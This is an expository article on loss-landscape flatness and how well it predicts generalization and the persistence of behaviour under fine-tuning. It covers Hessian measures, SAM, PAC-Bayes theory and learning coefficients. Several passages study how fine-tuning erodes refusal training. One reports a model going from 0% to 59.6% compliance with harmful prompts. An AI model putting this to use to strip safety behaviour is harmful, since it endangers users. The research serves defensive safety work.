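# Loss landscape flatness as a predictor of which learned behaviors persist and transfer

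## What flatness means and how it is measured

Flatness describes how little a trained neural network's error grows when its weights, the numbers it learned in training, change slightly. Researchers have proposed flatness as a sign that a network will do well on new data, that its abilities will survive further training, that a backdoor (a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger) will resist removal, and that an input designed to fool it will also fool other networks. Flatness might also be useful in AI safety. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and other people then retrain those models for their own purposes. If flatness could predict which behaviors persist, developers could check before release whether the refusals are likely to survive retraining.

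The usefulness of flatness as a predictor depends on two questions. The first is whether measured flatness correctly ranks models, or the separate behaviors of one model, by how well they persist and transfer. The second is whether making a model flatter changes what persists, or whether flatness only occurs alongside some other cause.

The idea goes back to Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who argued in 1997 that the weights of a network at a flat minimum need little numerical precision. Takeishi (2026) ties this argument to Occam's razor in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*. A network whose weights need few digits has a short description, and models with short descriptions ought to generalize.

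### Weights, loss and fine-tuning

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A mid-sized language model has several billion of them. The model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss is a number that measures how badly a network does on a set of examples. For language models it is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss on a token is 0 if the model gave it a probability of 1, and about 0.69 if the probability was one half.

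Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. The training program moves all the weights a small step against the gradient, scaled by a setting called the learning rate, then computes a new gradient and repeats. The program usually estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples to save time, which is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Most language models are trained with Adam, a variant that also rescales the step for each weight.

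A model's first and longest training run is its pretraining. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) traces the training history of OLMo-2 7B, an open model trained on 4 trillion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of a more selective mix. Fine-tuning continues training from the finished weights on a smaller and narrower dataset, such as medical questions or examples of polite conversation. The fine-tuning loss normally has no term for older abilities, and these tend to weaken, which researchers call forgetting. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights each on a dialogue dataset, and all four lost some general ability. Persistence is how much of a behavior remains after further training on other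 data.

### The loss landscape and its curvature

A network's weights define one point in a space with one dimension per weight. The loss landscape gives each point in that space a height equal to the loss there. A trained network sits low in a valley of this landscape. Fine-tuning moves the network sideways, and how much the original loss rises depends on how far the network moves and how steep the valley walls are in that direction. A basin is a region in which a measured ability stays almost unchanged.

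Close to the current weights w, a standard approximation from calculus gives the loss after a small move Δ:

L(w + Δ) ≈ L(w) + gᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j measures how the slope along weight i changes as weight j changes. Late in training g is small, so the last (curvature) term accounts for most of the change.

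The eigenvectors of the Hessian are mutually perpendicular directions. Each has an eigenvalue, which is the curvature of the loss along that direction. Ignoring the slope, a step of length r along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by ½λr², so the loss is flat along a direction whose eigenvalue is zero. The eigenvalues add up to the trace of the Hessian, which is also the sum of its diagonal entries.

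For a model with 7 billion weights, the matrix H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody computes it in full. Measurement is still possible because a program can multiply H by a chosen vector v without building H. It computes the gradient, takes the inner product of the gradient with v, and differentiates the result with respect to the weights.

### Average, worst-case and directional sharpness

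Sharpness is the opposite of flatness, but the word has no settled definition. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) uses it only for the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (or of a version adjusted for the optimizer) and warns that other works define it differently. These definitions differ enough to reverse a conclusion, so it helps to give each measure its own name.

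Average sharpness is the expected rise in loss under random noise. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, work with definitions that reduce, in their plainest form, to

average over random e of [L(w + e) − L(w)] ≈ (ρ²/2) · tr(H)

where each weight receives independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation ρ and tr(H) is the trace. The slope drops out because random noise points uphill as often as downhill. Measuring it can be as simple as the formula suggests: add noise to the weights, record the new loss, repeat, average. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use Gaussian noise in this way as a test of how sensitive a pretrained model is, with no particular fine-tuning task in mind. For the trace itself, *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the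 Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes an estimate that averages eᵀHe over random vectors e. The noise test and the trace agree only for small noise. At larger noise the landscape stops looking like a simple bowl, and *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) reports that measures taken at a finite distance can differ substantially from their infinitesimal versions in how well they explain generalization.

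Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise available within a fixed distance:

max over ‖e‖ ≤ ρ of [L(w + e) − L(w)] ≈ (ρ²/2) · λ₁

where ‖e‖ is the length of e and λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. The approximation holds at a minimum. Elsewhere, as Andriushchenko and colleagues point out, the slope takes over and the same quantity is roughly ρ times the length of the gradient, so for a network that has not finished training it measures something else.

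The usual way to find λ₁ is power iteration, which *PyHessian* (2019) describes as a short loop. The method starts with a random vector scaled to length 1, then repeatedly multiplies it by H and scales the result back to length 1. Each multiplication stretches the part of the vector along the most strongly curved direction more than any other part, so the vector gradually aligns with that direction, and the amount of stretching converges to its eigenvalue.

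Directional sharpness is the curvature along one given direction u, for instance the actual change in weights that a fine-tuning run produced. Watts and colleagues define it as

κ(u) = uᵀHu / ‖u‖²

The curvature κ of the old loss along the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights never exceeds λ₁, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H. Averaged over all possible directions, κ equals tr(H)/n for a network with n weights. Of these measures, κ is the most directly related to forgetting, since half of κ times the squared distance moved approximates the rise in the old loss. However, κ cannot be computed before fine-tuning because the direction is not yet known.

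All of these measures depend on the scale of the weights, which can change without changing the network's outputs. "Adaptive" versions reduce this problem by scaling each weight's perturbation to the size of that weight.

### Cheaper estimates for large models

Power iteration is hard to run on large language models. Kalra and colleagues note that these models' fast routines for attention, the step that relates tokens to each other, typically don't compute second derivatives, and that the iteration can take hundreds of rounds and sometimes fails to converge. Most studies have therefore used models with about 10 million weights.

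Kalra and colleagues use critical sharpness as a substitute. They step in the direction of the next training update, doubling the step size until the loss exceeds its starting value, then narrow down the crossing point by repeated halving. If the crossing comes at learning rate η*, the critical sharpness is 2/η*. This usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss and no second derivatives. The result approximates a directional sharpness, but Kalra and colleagues divide uᵀHu by uᵀg, whereas Watts and colleagues divide it by ‖u‖². The two measures are equal when the update is the plain gradient. They differ for an Adam update, so figures from the two papers are not comparable.

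Flatness can also be estimated from the Fisher information matrix. The model writes its own answer to a prompt, and we compute the gradient of that answer's log-probability and square the gradient's length. Averaging over many prompts and answers gives the Fisher trace, which needs only ordinary gradients. *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2020) treats this trace as a measure of local curvature. The justification is that the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian of the loss when the model's probabilities match those of the data. Real models match the data only approximately, so the Fisher trace approximates curvature better in some cases than in others.

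### Sharpness-aware minimization

To find out whether flatness causes anything, researchers need a way to change it. The most common is sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced. Ordinary training looks for weights with a low loss. SAM looks for weights whose whole neighborhood has a low loss:

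min over w of max over ‖e‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + e)

Solving the inner maximum exactly at every step would cost far too much, so SAM approximates it. One update runs as follows.

1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights w on a batch of examples.
2. Set e = ρg/‖g‖, a step of length ρ straight uphill. To first order this is the worst nearby point.
3. Compute a second gradient, at w + e, on the same batch.
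4. Return to w and take an ordinary downhill step from there, using the second gradient.

The second gradient is approximately g + ρHg/‖g‖. This is the gradient of L + ρ‖g‖, so SAM lowers both the loss and its steepness. Computing two gradients per update roughly doubles the computation, so Foret and colleagues gave the competing method up to twice as many passes through the data to make the comparison fair. In their tests on the image dataset CIFAR-10, SAM reduced the test error of one standard network from 2.2% to 1.6%. They found ρ = 0.05 to be a solid default.

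The kind of sharpness SAM reduces depends on the batch size, although its objective suggests worst-case sharpness. Wen, Ma and Li (2022) proved in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* that SAM reduces the largest eigenvalue when every step uses all the data, and the trace when each step uses one example. Their proofs assume a very small ρ and learning rate, and the mechanism behind them need not hold for the batch sizes in between, which are the ones people use. Watts and colleagues, who pretrained language models with small batches, say only that they "intuitively expect" a lower trace. So when a SAM-trained model forgets less, finding out which kind of flatness it gained requires a separate measurement.

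### The learning rate as a limit on sharpness

The learning rate also limits the curvature of the valleys where gradient descent can settle. In a one-dimensional valley with curvature a, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the bottom by 1 − ηa. If a is greater than 2/η, that factor is below −1, so every step overshoots to the other side and lands farther from the bottom than before.

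Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained real networks on the full dataset at every step and found that the largest eigenvalue rose to roughly this limit, 2/η, and hovered there while the loss kept falling unevenly. They called this the edge of stability. When they cut the learning rate in one run, raising the limit from 200 to 300, the eigenvalue immediately began to rise again. A high learning rate thus keeps a network flatter, and the usual practice of lowering the rate toward the end of training allows it to sharpen.

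It is less certain how far this carries over to language models. Under SGD the sharpness does not settle at a fixed value, and under Adam the limit applies to a rescaled Hessian. Rofin and colleagues write that there is no definitive proof that language models follow the same pattern. Kalra and colleagues found evidence consistent with it when they measured the critical sharpness of OLMo-2 7B across its published checkpoints. It dropped early, then rose through the rest of training as the learning rate fell. In *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2026) found that in small image networks, learning rates above a critical value gave lower sharpness but also larger weights as they increased. This complicates using the learning rate to control flatness, because a benefit from a higher rate may not come from flatness.

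### Flatness belongs to a particular loss

Each of these measures depends on the choice of L. Computing the loss on different examples changes the Hessian, even when the weights stay the same, so a model is flat or sharp only with respect to a particular L.

Kalra and colleagues took the pretrained OLMo-2 7B, computed a training update from mostly mathematical data, and measured how far the model could move along that update before various losses began to rise. By this measure, the loss on general web text was about ten times as sharp as the losses on the other tasks they tried, even though the weights and direction were the same. Some of that gap may reflect slope rather than curvature, because an update that barely lowers a loss at first will soon start to raise it. Whatever the cause, a single sharpness figure for the model would have hidden this difference.

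The problem is worse for safety behaviors because they make up so little of the training data. Suppose one training example in 10,000 is a refusal. If the loss on refusals has a curvature of 1,000 along some direction, it adds only 0.1 to the curvature of the whole training loss, so the training loss can be flat even where the loss on refusals is very sharp.

The remedy is to measure a behavior loss, which is computed only on examples of one behavior. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) split alignment into separate skills, assign each skill a distribution of prompts with ideal responses, and score the model by the average log-probability it gives those responses. The negative of that score is a behavior loss. For refusal, the prompts are harmful requests and the ideal responses are refusals. Each skill then has its own Fisher matrix, trace and steep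 directions. A behavior loss is still an indirect measure, because the probability of a reference refusal can fall a good deal before the model starts to comply.

A small example shows why the choice of measure matters as much as the choice of loss. A network has 100 weights and two behaviors, A and B, each at the minimum of its own behavior loss. The Hessian of A is diag(100, 0, …, 0), so all its curvature lies along the first weight. The Hessian of B is the identity matrix, so its curvature is 1 in every direction. For a random update of length r to n weights, Springer and colleagues give the expected rise in loss as r²/(2n) times the trace of the Hessian. The trace is 100 for both behaviors, so an update of length 0.1 gives both an expected rise of 0.005.

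| | Behavior A | Behavior B |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | 100 | 100 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 100 | 1 |
| Average rise in loss, random update of length 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Rise for the same length along the first weight | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Rise for the same length along any other weight | 0 | 0.005 |

Average sharpness is the same for both behaviors. Worst-case sharpness is a hundred times higher for A, which is the right comparison if fine-tuning changes the first weight, but A is safer than B if fine-tuning changes any other weight instead. Only the directional measure is right in both cases, and it requires knowing the direction of the update. The behaviors also respond differently to random updates, despite their equal average sharpness. Every random update damages B by exactly 0.005, while about two in three damage A less than that and a few damage it several times more.

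Measured behaviors fall somewhere between A and B. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) computed separate Fisher matrices for refusals and for science question answering in each block of an instruction-tuned language model. They then divided the largest eigenvalue by the sum of the 64 largest. Behavior A would score 1 on this scale and behavior B would score 1/64. The refusals scored 0.491 and the science questions 0.271, so the refusals look more like A, with much of their curvature in a few directions. An update along those directions could do disproportionate harm.

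The same experiments show why a single flatness measurement should be interpreted cautiously. Extra training on refusals cut the largest eigenvalues by roughly a factor of 100 in most layers, which made the refusals much flatter by this measure. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instruction examples then raised sharpness in one part of the last layer 11.2-fold for refusals, compared with 1.2-fold for the science questions. After fine-tuning, a Llama model with the extra refusal training went from complying with none of the harmful test prompts to complying with 59.6% of them. Guo and colleagues also used fixed target answers instead of answers sampled from the model. A model that already gives the target refusal a probability near 1 produces tiny gradients on it, so some of the hundredfold drop may reflect only how well the model had learned those particular refusals.

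## Theory on whether flat solutions generalize

A network that fits its training examples may still do badly on new ones. The generalization gap is the difference between its average loss on new data and its average loss on the training data. A large network can usually reach a training loss near zero at many points in weight space, some with a small gap and some with a large one. Two mathematical arguments suggest that flatness should distinguish these points, but both also require assumptions about things other than flatness. In the formulas below, n is the number of training examples and d is the number of weights.

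### The description-length argument

Suppose someone has to send a trained network as a string of bits, and so must round each weight. If the loss has curvature a along a weight, a rounding error of size s raises the loss by about ½as². A sender who accepts a rise of t can round that weight to within √(2t/a). A flat network therefore has a shorter description than a sharp one, since cutting the curvature along a weight a hundredfold lets the sender round it ten times more coarsely, which saves log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

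The next step goes from a short description to good generalization. At most 2ᵇ networks have a description of b bits. A bad network has only a small chance of fitting n random examples by luck, and if there are few candidates, it is unlikely that any of them gets lucky. A standard counting argument makes this precise. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √[(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

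This assumes that the training and test examples are drawn independently from the same source, and that the sender and receiver agreed on the code before seeing the training data. The saving in bits also assumes that rounding errors in different weights do not compound.

The guarantee is weak for large networks. For a network with a million weights, stored at one bit each and trained on 50,000 images, the extra term in the bound is about 2.6. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound does not rule out any error rate. The argument still gives a reason to prefer the flatter of two networks, but it does not show that either will generalize.

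### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes theory replaces rounding with random noise. It bounds the average loss of a whole cloud of networks instead of the loss of one. The analyst fixes a probability distribution P over weights before seeing any data, then picks a second distribution Q after training. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss averaged over Q ≤ training loss averaged over Q + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n]

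KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P.

Flatness affects the bound through the choice of Q. Let P be Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ around zero, and let Q be the same noise around the trained weights w. Then KL(Q‖P) = ‖w‖²/2σ², and the training loss averaged over Q is about L(w) + (σ²/2)·tr(H), which is the average sharpness formula again. Larger noise shrinks the KL term but raises the averaged loss in proportion to the trace. A flat network has a small trace, so it can tolerate more noise and gets a better bound.

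For example, a network might be trained on 50,000 examples and have a weight vector of norm 10. If it still works with noise of 0.1 on every weight, the test loss of its noisy versions is at most about 0.22 above their training loss. If it tolerates noise of only 0.01, that margin grows to 2.2 and the bound is vacuous.

The bound covers the noisy networks, so applying it to the trained network requires the further assumption that noise does not lower the test loss. The bound also depends on the length of w, so a flatter network with larger weights can have a worse bound. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, point out that bounds of this kind for general architectures usually depend on the size or number of the weights as well as the sharpness. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima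 and Generalization*, add that the bounds Foret and colleagues offered for SAM depend on the number of weights and may be vacuous in many cases. They depend on this number because SAM fixes the total length ρ of the perturbation, which allows noise of only about ρ/√d on each of the d weights.

### The rescaling objection

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) shows that the usual measures of flatness can change while the network's outputs stay the same. The argument uses ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights that lead into such a unit doubles its output, and halving the weights that lead out of it cancels the change. The network still computes the same function, so it generalizes equally well, but the loss has different curvature at the new weights.

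Two weights are enough to show the effect. Let a network multiply its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and train it to output 1 when the input is 1:

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

Every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 has zero loss and computes the same function. The Hessian at such a point has diagonal entries w₂² and w₁² and off-diagonal entries of 1.

| | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output for input x | x | x |
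| Trace of the Hessian | 2 | 100.01 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Loss after adding 0.1 to w₂ | 0.005 | 0.5 |

Sharpness keeps increasing without limit farther along the curve. Dinh and colleagues proved more generally that in ReLU networks, any minimum with some curvature has an equivalent whose largest eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had defined flatness as the size of the connected region where the error stays roughly constant. That measure also fails here, because the region runs along the whole curve and so has infinite volume for every minimum.

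Rescaling a ReLU network can make it arbitrarily sharp, but not always arbitrarily flat. In the example, the trace never falls below 2. The objection therefore refutes the claim that sharp networks generalize badly, but leaves open whether the flattest ones generalize well. Other ways of writing a network remove that limit. Weight normalization, a common technique, stores a weight vector as a length and a separate direction vector v, and only the direction of v affects the function. Making v ten times longer leaves the function unchanged and divides the curvature along v by 100. Dinh and colleagues conclude that flatness has no bearing on generalization until one specifies how the network represents its weights.

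They trace the problem to a mismatch between the arguments for flatness and the measures of it. Changing the coordinates changes the trace but not the KL divergence. Description length also stays the same in the example, because moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) lets the sender round w₁ ten times more coarsely but requires rounding w₂ ten times more finely. Rescaling therefore makes the trace an unreliable summary of flatness, but it does not refute the underlying argument.

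The objection is also weaker for persistence than for generalization. Generalization depends only on the function a network computes, but fine-tuning changes the weights, and adding 0.1 to w₂ raises the loss a hundred times as much at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1). A measure that ignores scale could miss this difference in fragility.

### Measures that account for scale

The simplest reply to Dinh and colleagues is to multiply each diagonal entry of the Hessian by the square of the corresponding weight and add the results. This gives 1 + 1 = 2 at (1, 1) and 100 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 100 = 2 at (10, 0.1). The adaptive sharpness measures mentioned earlier follow this principle.

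In *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020) give a reason for this scaling. They surround each training example with a small cloud of nearby points, which lets them split the generalization gap exactly into two parts, representativeness and feature robustness. Representativeness measures how badly the clouds together approximate the true data distribution, and feature robustness measures how much the loss changes inside the clouds. If the training data represent the distribution well, feature robustness accounts for nearly all of the gap.

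To connect this with weights, they divide the network at one layer. The earlier layers turn an input x into a list of features φ(x), and the chosen layer multiplies those features by its weights w. For any matrix A,

w(φ(x) + Aφ(x)) = (w + wA)φ(x)

The left side changes only the features, while the right side changes only the weights, by wA. Both give the same output, so robustness to small changes in features is equivalent to flatness under weight changes of the form wA. These changes grow in proportion to w, so the resulting measure, relative flatness, multiplies curvature by the size of the weights. Rescaling layers does not change this measure.

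The derivation assumes that the network is at a local minimum of its training loss, that every input has one definite label, and that the correct label stays the same when the features change slightly. Petzka and colleagues consider the last assumption reasonable for image classification, where a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. That assumption depends on the features as well as the data, so a network with poor features can be flat and still generalize badly. Representativeness is also hard to determine, because nobody knows the true distribution, and the worst-case bound on it gets weaker as the number of features grows.

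Han, Adilova and Petzka (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, intervened on relative flatness to test whether generalization depends on it. They used grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data early and begins to generalize only much later. Relative flatness and neural collapse, a tight clustering of the features by class, both appeared near the onset of generalization. Encouraging or preventing neural collapse did not change how well the networks generalized. Pushing networks away from flat solutions delayed generalization, even on datasets and architectures that do not usually show grokking. Han and colleagues call relative flatness "potentially necessary" for generalization.

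Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a flaw in the quantity that this experiment changed. For one example with features h and predicted class probabilities p, the relative flatness of the last layer is

‖h‖² · tr(WᵀPW), where P = diag(p) − ppᵀ

and W has one row of weights per class. The training penalty used a simpler upper bound, ‖W‖²‖h‖²(1 − ‖p‖²), where ‖W‖² is the sum of all the squared weights. But adding the same vector to every row of W raises all the class scores equally, and the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, ignores a change common to all of them. The predictions and the exact relative flatness stay the same while the upper bound can grow without limit.

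With two classes and a single feature, for example, the rows could be 1 and −1, or 11 and 9. Both classifiers make identical predictions, but ‖W‖² is 2 for the first and 202 for the second. Statisticians often set the row of one reference class to zero, and Opazo proved that this doubles the bound on average compared with rows that sum to zero.

A penalty on this bound can therefore push two identical classifiers toward different predictions. Opazo observed this in 45 paired tests of a single training step, on arithmetic and image models. Subtracting the average row from W before computing the bound removed the problem. In longer runs on CIFAR-10 images, the penalties suppressed generalization substantially and reversibly, but the evidence that they delayed generalization specifically after memorization was less consistent. Han and colleagues' intervention did affect generalization, but it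 is less clear how much of the effect came from flatness itself.

Opazo found a separate error in using the same bound to guarantee robustness. At a minimum of the training loss, the slopes of the loss on individual examples average to zero, but each slope can be nonzero. In a small counterexample, three training examples share the same input, two with label 1 and one with label 0. The best fit gives label 1 a probability of two thirds, and the slope for every example is still nonzero. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a label-1 example over 210 times as much as the curvature formula allows. Likewise, a model at a minimum of its overall training loss may not be at a minimum of its loss on refusals, so curvature alone can badly underestimate how fast refusals deteriorate.

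### Flat solutions that fail on new data

Wen and colleagues asked whether the flattest networks always generalize. They used a simple task in which each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the correct label is the product of the first two. They trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and defined the flattest as those with the lowest Hessian trace among all that fit the training data exactly. Whether the flattest networks generalized depended on small details of the hidden layer.

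| Hidden layer | Do all the flattest networks generalize? | Did SAM find a network that generalizes? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| With bias | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalization | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

A bias is a constant added to a unit's input. Batch normalization divides each unit's output by its typical size across the training examples, and layer normalization divides all the units' outputs on one input by their combined size. The proof for batch normalization needs a special condition on the training set, though SAM succeeded without that condition.

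A unit with a bias can respond to one training example and output zero for every other input. A network with one such unit per example fits the training data perfectly, but with 100 examples and d = 30, it fails on practically all of the roughly one billion possible inputs. It is still one of the flattest networks. When the squared error is zero, the trace equals twice the squared length of the gradient of the network's output, averaged over the training examples. For this task the trace cannot fall below 4√(d + 1), about 22. Both the memorizing network and a four-unit network that computes the product correctly reach that minimum. The trace depends only on the network near its training examples, so it does not reflect how differently the two perform on other inputs.

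When SAM used one example per step, it reached a much flatter solution than ordinary gradient descent with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but it generalized much worse. Its performance on new data began to decline after 4,000 passes through the training set.

Without a bias, the proof that flat networks generalize relies on the weights being small. A low trace forces the weights to be small, and small weights prevent overfitting once there are roughly d·log d training examples. A low trace does not imply small weights in the memorizing network, where a unit needs large weights and a very large bias to respond to only one input. A scale-adjusted measure, which multiplies each curvature by its squared weight and adds up the results, would have ranked the correct network as flatter than the memorizing one, which the plain trace fails to do. With d = 30, this measure is 8 for the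 correct four-unit network and about 409 for one that memorizes and outputs zero on everything else.

The result for layer normalization is harder to interpret, because flat memorizing networks exist there too, yet SAM found a network that generalizes. Wen and colleagues conclude that SAM must benefit from some mechanism besides low sharpness. An experiment in which SAM helps is therefore weak evidence that flatness was the reason.

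The flattest solution can also differ from the one with the smallest weights. Matveev and colleagues analyzed a very simple linear network trained on one data point and found cases in which neither solution had the lowest expected error. They suggest that flat minima may generalize well in some matrix problems only because they lie close to solutions of low norm.

Adjusting for scale does not remove every counterexample. Schliserman and colleagues built one in stochastic convex optimization, where the loss is a convex function of the weights and there are no layers to rescale. They define flatness about as strictly as possible, requiring the loss to be exactly zero everywhere within a distance ρ of the solution.

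In this construction, each example is a random string of zeros and ones, with one digit per weight. A one selects the corresponding weight, and every example also selects one extra weight that has no digit. The loss on an example is zero as long as the vector of selected weights has length at most ρ, and rises quadratically beyond that. With n examples and 2ⁿ digits, there is a good chance that some digit is zero in every training example. Setting the corresponding weight to 1 and all others to zero then gives a training loss of zero, which stays zero after any move of length up to ρ. But about half of all new examples select that weight, and the loss on those is ½(1 − ρ)². Another solution sets the extra weight to ρ and all others to zero. Its loss on new data is zero, but it lies at the edge of the flat region, so the training loss rises as soon as the extra weight grows.

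The failing solution is flat because no training example depends on the weight in question. The training loss can't show whether a flat direction is harmless or just untested by the data.

The same problem affects algorithms designed to find flat minima. Schliserman and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the exact worst-case loss near the current parameters can converge to a flat minimum with a high test loss. SAM can also generalize poorly, and it sometimes converges to a sharp minimum even though a flat one exists. Ordinary gradient descent with a suitable step size generalizes optimally in this setting.

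These are worst cases. The number of weights grows exponentially with the number of examples, so 100 examples would need about 10³⁰ weights. In these cases, the two algorithms also fail only with particular step sizes and a search radius larger than the true flat region. The same construction has flat solutions that generalize well, and it is still unknown whether there is a convex problem in which every flat solution generalizes poorly.

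### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a measure that no smooth change of coordinates can alter. Instead of curvature, it uses the volume of weight space around a solution where the loss is within ε of its minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and m is a whole number that matters less. A lower λ means nearly optimal weights are more plentiful. In this section λ no longer stands for an eigenvalue.

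Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains the exponent with two small examples. For the loss w², the weights with loss below ε form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = ½. For the loss a²b², the minimum consists of two crossing lines. The area with loss below ε shrinks like √ε, up to a logarithmic factor, so λ is again ½ despite the second weight. A quadratic bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2. Networks have a lower λ because many changes to their weights leave the output unchanged.

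For the network with L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the measure gives λ = ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), because at each point the loss rises in one direction and stays constant along the curve w₁w₂ = 1. A change of coordinates rescales volumes, which changes the constant c but not λ.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe the coefficient λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify weights with half the excess loss. This interpretation in bits connects λ to the first argument for flatness.

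The drawback of this invariance is that the exact coefficient does not capture steepness, which determines how much damage a fine-tuning update does. The coefficient depends on how the loss behaves as ε goes to zero, so the losses w² and 100w² have the same coefficient, although a step of fixed length raises the second a hundred times as much.

What the theory offers in exchange is a precise comparison between solutions. A Bayesian learner does not pick one set of weights. It gives every set a probability in proportion to φ(w)·exp(−nL(w)), where φ is the learner's prior and L is the average training loss. The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its total share before normalization, so a lower free energy means a higher probability. Around a solution w*, Watanabe's theorem gives

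F ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n

with smaller terms left out. If solutions a and b have the same loss, the first term cancels:

F_a − F_b ≈ (λ_a − λ_b) log n

If λ_a exceeds λ_b by 1 and there are 10,000 training examples, the learner favors b by about 10,000 to 1, up to the omitted terms.

A difference in loss eventually outweighs a difference in λ, since n grows faster than log n. Suppose solution a has a loss 0.01 lower than solution b but a λ 10 higher. The learner favors b up to about 9,100 examples and a beyond that, so adding data can abruptly change the favored solution. This is one reason to compare flatness only at matched loss.

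The same coefficient, λ, also affects generalization. Levine explains that the expected error of the learner's averaged prediction is about λ/n if the network can represent the true distribution exactly. This is the closest result to a theorem that flat solutions generalize. However, it only covers new data from the same source as the training data, and Levine notes that a low coefficient does not rule out a shortcut that works in training but fails elsewhere.

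The comparison is exact for Bayesian learning in the limit of many examples. It does not necessarily hold for gradient descent, which follows a single path and may never reach the region with the lowest free energy. Wang and Murfet call the link between Bayesian learning and gradient descent "a hypothesis rather than a theorem", though one with some experimental support.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, distinguish which solution the theory prefers from when training reaches it. They derived formulas for λ in small networks trained on modular addition, where each hidden unit a solution uses typically adds a fixed amount to λ. On this account, grokking is a move from a memorizing solution with high λ to a generalizing one with lower λ. Estimates of λ during training tracked the onset of generalization. The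 theory does not predict how long the move takes.

For larger networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling. The sampling starts at the trained weights and takes small gradient steps with added random noise, while a spring-like term pulls the weights back toward the start. The estimate is the average rise in loss above its starting value, multiplied by a constant. This resembles a noise test in which the noise spreads out along flat directions. The pull depends on ordinary distance in weight space, so the estimate is not fully invariant in the way the exact coefficient is.

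Chen and Murfet (2025) identified another limit of learning coefficient estimates in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. They split the patterns in text into components of different strength and showed, under certain assumptions, that components below a threshold do not affect the estimates. An estimate made on general text may therefore miss a behavior as rare as refusal, for the same reason that the curvature of the whole training loss does.

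## Theory on what later training erases

Persistence is a simpler problem for theory than generalization because it does not depend on unseen data. Fine-tuning moves the weights from one point to another, and the loss on the original training data has a definite value at both. The theory only has to estimate how much that loss increases, using what is known at the starting point.

### The quadratic forgetting formula

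Let L be the loss on the old behavior and Δ the total change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. The expansion of L given earlier has a slope term, gᵀΔ, and a curvature term, ½ΔᵀHΔ. At a minimum of L the slope is zero, which leaves

L(w + Δ) − L(w) ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ = ½ ‖Δ‖² κ(Δ)

Forgetting is therefore half the squared distance moved times the directional sharpness. Halving the distance cuts forgetting by three quarters, while halving the sharpness along the update cuts it by half.

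Since κ never exceeds the largest eigenvalue λ₁, the loss rises by at most about ½λ₁‖Δ‖². *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) used this bound to argue that networks at flat minima forget less. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applied it to language models fine-tuned on one task after another, and found that models forgot a task less when training on it had ended in a flatter minimum (R² = 0.85).

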